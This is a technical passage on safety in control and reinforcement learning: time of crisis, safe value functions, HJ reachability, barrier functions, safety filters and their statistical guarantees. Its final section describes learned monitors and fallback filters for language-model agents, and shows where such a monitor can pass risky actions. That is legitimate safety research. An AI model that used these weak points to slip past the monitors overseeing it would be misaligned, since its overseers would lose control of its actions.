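The time of crisis is zero in the viability kernel. Suppose the cart's wall is a line that the cart can cross but should not. A cart that starts at x = 1.5, v = −2 and brakes fully is beyond the line from time 1 to time 3, so its time of crisis is 2. In general, the time of crisis is twice the speed at which the cart crosses the line under full braking. The plant never returns from outside its kernel, so its time of crisis there is infinite (direct calculation).

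*A viability analysis for a bio-economic model* (2001) applies the time of crisis to a fishery and identifies situations in which overfishing is irreversible.

Doyen and Saint-Pierre show how to compute the time of crisis from a viability kernel by adding one variable to the system. This variable decreases at rate 1 while the system is outside the constraint set and stays constant while it is inside. The time of crisis is the smallest initial value of the variable for which the system can be controlled so that the variable never becomes negative. Existing viability algorithms can therefore compute it, but the extra variable makes the grid larger.

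The time of crisis differs from the time needed to return for good, which *A Mathematical Framework for Resilience* (2018) calls the recovery time. The cart's recovery time is 3, because it includes the first time unit, before the cart crosses the line (direct calculation). According to Bayen (2016), the time of crisis equals the minimum time to reach the constraint set if that set is viable, since the system can stay there once it arrives.

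If the constraint set is not viable, returning to the kernel as fast as possible may not be the best way to limit the violation. *Minimal time crisis versus minimum time to reach a viability kernel* compares the two goals in a predator-prey model where the controller can increase the predators' death rate. *Viability analysis and minimal time problems for the Lotka-Volterra prey-predator model* is a related study that aims to keep the number of prey above a threshold. It finds that, from many starting states, the prey spend less time below the threshold when the controller minimizes the time of crisis.

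The time of crisis is useful even if no state is viable. *Penalty function method for the minimal time crisis problem* (Boumaza, Bayen and Rapaport, 2021) considers a point that circles the origin at an angular speed between 1 and 3. On the unit circle, the paper's first constraint set allows only the upper half, so the point cannot stay in the set forever. The best strategy is to move at speed 1 in the upper half and speed 3 in the lower half, so that each lap includes 3.14 time units inside the set and 1.05 outside (direct calculation).

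Minimizing the time of crisis is mathematically awkward because the cost jumps from 0 to 1 whenever the trajectory leaves the constraint set. In *Second-order analysis for the time crisis problem*, Bayen and Pfeiffer (2019) derive conditions that an optimal control must satisfy, but assume that the trajectory crosses the boundary at an angle. Boumaza and colleagues replace the jump with a continuous approximation, which also works for trajectories that touch the boundary tangentially.

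### What a safe value function does outside the kernel

The guarantee of a safe value function covers only viable starting states. Outside the kernel, with zero reward, the optimal controller delays failure as long as possible. From x = 1.5 and v = −2, the cart therefore brakes fully, which delays the crash from 0.75 to 1 time unit and halves its speed (direct calculation). The value function does not account for the lower speed. It is also constant throughout the kernel, so it does not reward returning to a smaller certified set.

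Massiani and colleagues leave the reader to work out the higher penalty threshold needed when failure is not absorbing. If each entry into the failure set incurs a penalty p and the highest reward anywhere is R_max ≥ 0, the total reward after the first failure, discounted to the moment of failure, is at most R_max·τ, so adding this amount to the general threshold is enough. For the cart with a speed limit of 2, τ = 2 and rewards between 0 and 1, the sufficient penalty rises from 3.44 to 5.44 (direct calculation).

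Penalizing every unit of time spent in the failure set encourages the system to leave quickly, which a penalty applied only on entry does not do. With zero reward, the value is then −p times a discounted time of crisis. For the cart at x = 1.5 with v = −2, the discounted time is 1.64 for τ = 10, and it approaches the undiscounted time of 2 as τ grows (direct calculation). Because of the discount, a longer violation may still have a higher value than a shorter one if it happens later.

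The table compares what each framework offers a system that has left its safe set.

| Framework | Tool | What it provides | Does it rule out failure on the way back? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Viability theory | Capture basin | The states that can reach a chosen target | Yes |
| Viability theory | Minimal time of crisis | The least total time outside the constraint set | No, but it measures how long the violation lasts |
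| HJ reachability | Reach-avoid value | The best achievable margin for reaching the target safely | Yes, if the value is positive |
| CBF | Barrier inequality outside the set | An approach to the certified set, possibly without ever reaching it | Only if it holds wherever h ≥ h(0) and none of those states is a failure |
| SVF | Zero-reward value | The longest possible delay before failure | No, and it has no preference for a smaller certified set |

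## One objective for task and safety, or a separate safety filter

With a safe value function, the task objective includes a failure penalty, and a single optimization produces the controller. Viability kernels, Hamilton-Jacobi reachability and control barrier functions can instead supply a filter that corrects the control inputs chosen by a separate task controller. With exact functions, both approaches can reach the best return that safety permits. They differ mainly when a designer learns or approximates the functions, or wants to reuse them for a new task.

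### The case for one objective

A safety filter and a task controller can conflict. For example, the robot on the shelf receives −1 per time unit on the shelf and +1 while falling. Suppose τ = 10 and the fall lasts 1 time unit. Without a penalty, a robot that starts at x = 0.4 drives off the ledge. A filter that stops it at the ledge keeps it safe, but the task controller keeps commanding it to drive off, so it stays there forever and its return is −10. The best safe behavior is to drive to the far end, which gives a return of −2.59. A sufficiently large failure penalty makes that behavior optimal (direct calculation).

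This conflict also occurs in practice. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier studies in which a task controller that did not account for its safety filter kept requesting unsafe actions. The filter kept overriding them, and the system oscillated.

A single objective also suits standard reinforcement learning, which needs a reward signal but no model of the dynamics. Massiani and colleagues cite a benchmark where penalty methods found controllers that satisfied the constraints and outperformed an algorithm designed for constrained problems. They add that a designer who has found a valid CBF still has to design an optimal task controller, which is often as hard as finding the CBF. If the CBF and the controller both have to be learned from data, exploring for safety competes with exploring for the task.

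### The case for a separate filter

A filter depends on the dynamics, the input limits and the failure set, but not on the task, so an engineer can check it once and reuse it for every task on the same machine. A safe value function is specific to one task, and a new reward may require a new penalty, new training and a new check. The satellite, for example, needed a penalty of 111 for one reward and 136 for another.

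A filter is also easier to check. Verifying a barrier function requires testing an inequality at each state, using only the dynamics and the gradient there. A learned controller inherits the guarantee of a safe value function if it scores close enough to the optimum from every viable state, but the optimum is usually unknown.

A filter can also protect the system during training. A standard algorithm learns nothing from a penalty until the system has failed a few times, and Massiani and colleagues do not try to make learning safe. If the filter is also learned, the failures may just happen earlier. Tan and colleagues expect many failures when training starts with no knowledge of the dynamics. These failures are harmless in a simulator but not on a real robot.

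Tonkens and Herbert acknowledge that separating safety from performance can lead to suboptimal behavior, but they value the modularity.

### Training with the filter in place

Oh and colleagues prove that the loss of performance disappears if the task controller trains with a good enough filter in place. They allow random dynamics and replace the viability kernel with the largest set in which every state has an action that keeps all possible next states in the set. A *perfect* filter passes every action certain to keep the system in this set and replaces any other action with one that is.

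The theorem has three parts:

- Whatever the learning algorithm does, the system stays in the safe set throughout training.
- An algorithm that converges on ordinary problems of this type also converges with the filter in place.
- If the learned controller is within ε of the best possible return in the filtered environment, then the controller and filter together are within ε of the best safe controller.

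It assumes that a perfect, unchanging filter exists, that every run starts in the safe set, that the dynamics are fixed, and that the rewards are fixed and bounded. The second part only preserves whatever guarantee the algorithm already had.

The proof relies on the fact that a perfect filter leaves every safe action available and replaces every unsafe one with a safe one. Learning in the filtered environment is therefore equivalent to solving the safety-constrained problem. Massiani and colleagues use nearly the same fact to reduce their zero-risk problem to an ordinary one inside the viability kernel. So in the ideal case, the penalty and the filter lead to the same optimal return.

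The shelf robot shows why training with the filter helps. A robot that trains with the filter finds that pressing against the ledge earns −10 and driving away earns −2.59, so it learns to drive away. It needs no information about the filter, which is part of its environment. But the filter has to stay on after training. In the filtered environment, an unsafe request earns the same reward as the safe action that replaces it, so training does not teach the controller to avoid such requests.

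A perfect filter keeps even a poorly trained controller safe, though the controller earns less return. If safety depends on a safe value function instead, a controller that falls too far short of the optimum may fail.

The theorem does not cover filters that are safe but too restrictive. Suppose the unstable plant starts at x = 0.5 and receives a reward of |x| per time unit, with τ = 2. A filter that protects the whole kernel [−1, 1] lets the plant move to x = 1 and collect a total reward of 1.93. A filter that protects only [−0.5, 0.5] limits the total to 1, however well the controller is trained (direct calculation).

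Oh and colleagues tested the approach on two simulated tasks from the Safety Gymnasium benchmark. In one, a small car drives to a goal without hitting four pillars or the surrounding wall. In the other, it follows a circle as fast as possible without crossing the wall. The car has more than 40 observation variables, far too many for a grid, so they used reinforcement learning to train an approximate HJ value and a fallback controller. They built two filters from these:

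- The *value-based* filter trusts the learned value when it decides whether an action is safe.
- The *rollout-based* filter simulates the proposed action followed by the fallback controller, and allows the action only if the car comes to a stop without failing. A stopped car can stay safe forever, so this filter is valid even if the learned value is wrong.

Over five random seeds, the rollout-based filter had no safety violations on either task. The value-based filter had some, but fewer than either of the two unfiltered baselines. One baseline limited the expected cost of failures, and the other ended each run at a failure. The filtered controllers finished with returns at least as high as the baselines', and the rollout-based filter gave the highest return on the circle task.

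These results support training with a filter, but they don't compare it with a safe value function. Ending a run at a failure penalizes the failure by removing future rewards, but neither baseline used an explicit penalty above the guaranteed threshold.

### When a small risk of failure is acceptable

Penalties work less well when the designer is willing to accept some risk. Massiani and colleagues show this with a system that has one safe state and one failure state. In the safe state, one action keeps the system there and earns nothing, while the other earns a reward of 1 but leads to failure one step later. With a discount factor of 0.1, choosing the second action with probability θ gives a discounted risk of 0.1θ. If the designer limits this risk to 0.01, the best controller uses θ = 0.1.

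With a penalty p, the expected score is

θ − p·0.1θ = θ(1 − 0.1p).

If p is below 10, the best choice is θ = 1, which exceeds the risk limit by a factor of ten. If p is above 10, the best choice is θ = 0, which gives up all the reward. θ = 0.1 is optimal only when p = 10, but then every θ from 0 to 1 scores 0, so a learning algorithm could return any of these controllers, including the one that always fails.

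The best controller under a risk limit usually has to choose between actions at random. This is difficult to get from a single objective, because an ordinary optimal controller mixes two actions only if they are equally good, and then the objective does not determine how often to take each. *Strong duality*, a general result, guarantees a penalty for which at least one optimal controller also solves the risk-limited problem. A safe value function requires every optimal controller to do so, which is possible when the risk limit is zero. A filter can set the proportions directly, for example by allowing the second action only one in ten times it is requested.

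The example considers a single choice. If a system that stays in the safe state chooses again at every step, the limit allows a probability of 1/11 per step, and the critical penalty is still 10. A controller that uses this probability meets the limit of 0.01 on discounted risk but is certain to fail eventually (direct calculation), so a limit on discounted risk does not limit the probability of eventual failure.

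### Exact guarantees for approximate functions

If the dynamics are known, an HJ computation can repair an approximate barrier function. Tonkens and Herbert start the computation from a candidate CBF instead of the margin function. They prove that at every stage, the refined set contains only states that are viable or were already in the candidate set. Once the computation converges, the set contains only viable states. If the candidate is already a valid CBF, every intermediate result is also safe to use.

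For the cart, the valid but cautious function x − v² requires a distance of 4 at v = −2. Refining it over a horizon of 1 time unit reduces this distance to 2.5, and a horizon of 2 reduces it to 2, the true edge of the kernel. For the plant, an invalid candidate certifies [−1.5, 1.5]. Refinement shrinks this set to about [−1.18, 1.18] after 1 time unit and [−1.003, 1.003] after 5. Each result is less unsafe than the one before, but none is valid, because this computation converges only in the limit (direct calculation).

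Tonkens and Herbert tested the method in simulation on adaptive cruise control, a car that can only steer, a planar quadrotor and an inverted pendulum. The candidate function for cruise control left out friction, which helps a car brake, so it was too cautious at high speed. The refined function let the car hold its desired speed for longer. The method still needs a grid, and they typically consider at most six state variables.

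A neural network can also satisfy an exact guarantee, though perhaps only a weak one. In *ORN-CBF*, Derajić, Bernhard and Hönig (2025) train a network to predict a barrier function from a map of the obstacles a robot currently sees. The training targets are HJ values computed on a grid. An HJ value never exceeds the distance to the nearest obstacle, so the network predicts only the difference between the two, and its last layer cannot output a negative number. The predicted safe set therefore never overlaps an observed obstacle, even if the network is poorly trained.

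This does not make the set control invariant. When the cart approaches the wall, the correct difference is v²/2. A network that always predicted zero would satisfy the guarantee, but it would classify a cart at x = 1 with v = −2 as safe, although that cart is certain to crash (direct calculation).

Derajić and colleagues tested the filter on a ground robot with ten hardware runs per method. It succeeded in all ten, while three model predictive controllers succeeded in two, four and seven. A simpler network without the guarantee also succeeded in all ten, so this experiment gives no evidence that the guarantee helped. With ten successes in ten runs, the true failure rate could still be as high as 26% at 95% confidence (direct calculation). The predicted value sometimes fell slightly below zero, but a small buffer around the obstacles prevented collisions.

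### Statistical guarantees

Without a model of the dynamics, one can only test a learned function on samples. Tan and colleagues proposed two measures for this in 2023. *Validity* is the share of sampled states at which the function meets the conditions for a discrete-time CBF, and *coverage* is the share it classifies as safe. A function can easily score well on one and badly on the other.

The standard pole-balancing network had a validity of only 48% and a coverage of 77%. Using its value function to filter random actions kept the pole up for about 9 steps on average. Limiting the network's output raised the average to 21 steps but lowered coverage to 48%. Also training on examples of failure states brought validity close to 100%, but the best filter still did not prevent every failure in 100 test runs.

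Tan and colleagues describe such tests as a statistical argument for safety, not a proof. If 10,000 random states all pass, then at 95% confidence, up to 0.03% of states may still violate the conditions (direct calculation). A task controller that keeps pushing against the boundary may encounter those states far more often than random sampling would.

*Conformal prediction* gives a more precise statistical guarantee by using past errors to bound the next one. Jahanshahi and Chen use it for a system that measures its position with noise and has to estimate its velocity. They simulate 500 runs, record the largest estimation error in each, and use the 476th smallest, 0.0742, as the filter's error bound. If a new run comes from the same process as these 500, its largest error is equally likely to have any rank among the 501, so the chance that it stays within the bound is at least 476/501, or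 just over 95%.

The HJ computation then treats the remaining error, up to this bound, as a worst-case disturbance. If the starting estimate is in the computed safe set and the other assumed bounds hold, the true system stays safe for the whole run with at least 95% probability. In the paper's 5-second simulations of steering around round obstacles, the filter kept the system safe in more than 95% of runs.

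The guarantee has several limits:

- It needs calibration runs in which the true state is known.
- It applies only if the new run resembles the calibration runs. Changing the filter can change the errors, so Jahanshahi and Chen repeat the calibration until the bound settles.
- The 95% is an average over runs. A filter that always failed from one in twenty starting states could still satisfy it.
- It covers one run of fixed length. For twelve independent runs of 5 seconds, the guaranteed probability of avoiding failure falls to 54% (direct calculation).

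### Learned functions without a guarantee

Some methods are exact for the optimal function but lose their guarantee if the function is only approximate. *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter* (Sue, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) trains an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm on a special safety reward and uses the result to filter any task controller. The penalty for failure grows over time to cancel the discount. With γ = 0.99, it is 100 at the first step, 273 after 100 steps and about 15,000 after 500 (direct calculation). The discounted penalty therefore always outweighs the rewards collected before the failure, so a threshold of 0 separates safe states from those where failure is unavoidable, without any assumption about how long failure takes. But training runs must have a fixed maximum length, or the penalty could grow without limit.

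The learned function is not optimal, so Sue and colleagues raise the threshold by hand until the filter is cautious enough. For a simulated car, they searched over settings and chose a threshold of 67.38. With this threshold, the filter kept the car safe in all test runs and had the highest return of the methods that did so. They also used the approach to keep a soft robotic limb within a set region. Choosing a threshold by experiment is practical, but the search must be repeated for each new machine.

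Safe value functions face the same difficulty, since the penalty theorem does not cover neural networks. The theorems in *Viability of Future Actions* apply to finite sets of states and actions, but the paper also provides some experimental evidence by testing penalties with neural networks, using an algorithm that rewards random choices.

In one test, a pendulum starts upright and fails if it leans more than 90°. The reward draws it towards a lean of 40°, from which the motor is too weak to bring it back. With a failure penalty of 90, the trained controllers leaned towards the target but stayed within the range where they could recover. At higher temperatures, which give randomness more weight, they stayed closer to upright and withstood stronger noise in their actions. A simulated hopping robot with a penalty of 500 also became more robust, but it hopped more slowly and sometimes learned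 to stand still.

The paper suggests that the bonus for choosing actions at random can be larger where more actions are safe. In its gridworld, a state beside the cliff has three safe actions instead of four, which lowers the largest possible bonus per step by ln 4 − ln 3, or about 0.29, times the temperature. Controllers therefore tend to keep away from the cliff. A single objective can create a safety margin that a penalty alone does not provide, although the paper shows this robustness only by experiment.

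The bonus also counteracts the penalty. If an unsafe action has a value 1 lower than the only safe action, the controller almost never chooses it at a temperature of 0.1, but chooses it 27% of the time at a temperature of 1 (direct calculation). The penalty therefore has to grow with the temperature.

### Filters for language-model agents

Researchers have begun to apply safety filters to AI agents built on language models. Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, argue that most guardrails classify an agent's output and block it if it looks unsafe. Blocking is not always safe, because a car already heading for an obstacle will still hit it if the agent only refuses to act. Blocking may also come too late, since a series of actions that each look harmless can cause harm.

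Their filter uses an HJ value instead. The margin function measures real outcomes, such as the distance to an obstacle or the amount by which a user's bank balance exceeds a month's living costs. The agent receives only text, so the value function takes a *latent state*, an internal numerical summary of recent text and actions. A learned monitor estimates the lowest margin that will follow a proposed action. If the estimate is not positive, a fallback controller chooses a different action. Pandya and colleagues train the monitor and the fallback controller with the discounted safety Bellman equation.

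The filter does not need access to the agent's internal parameters, so the same filter can protect different language models. Pandya and colleagues tested it in simulated driving, online commerce and driver assistance. They report that it detected unsafe behavior more accurately than guardrails trained on indirect signals, without reducing task performance.

The theory identifies the largest safe set only when the value function is exact, and the trained monitor approximates that function. The equation for the value function also averages over random outcomes. Suppose an action leads to a state of value 1 with probability 0.9 and a state of value −1 with probability 0.1. The average is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8, so the monitor can allow the action despite a 10% chance of reaching a state from which failure is certain. An equation that used the worst outcome instead, as HJ reachability does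 with disturbances, would block the action.

The filter also depends on what the text contains. If a description of the braking cart gave its position but not its speed, the filter could not distinguish x = 3 with v = −2 from x = 3 with v = −3, although only the first is viable (direct calculation). Including earlier observations in the latent state helps, because the speed can be calculated from two positions at known times, but it does not help with a fact that never appears in the text.
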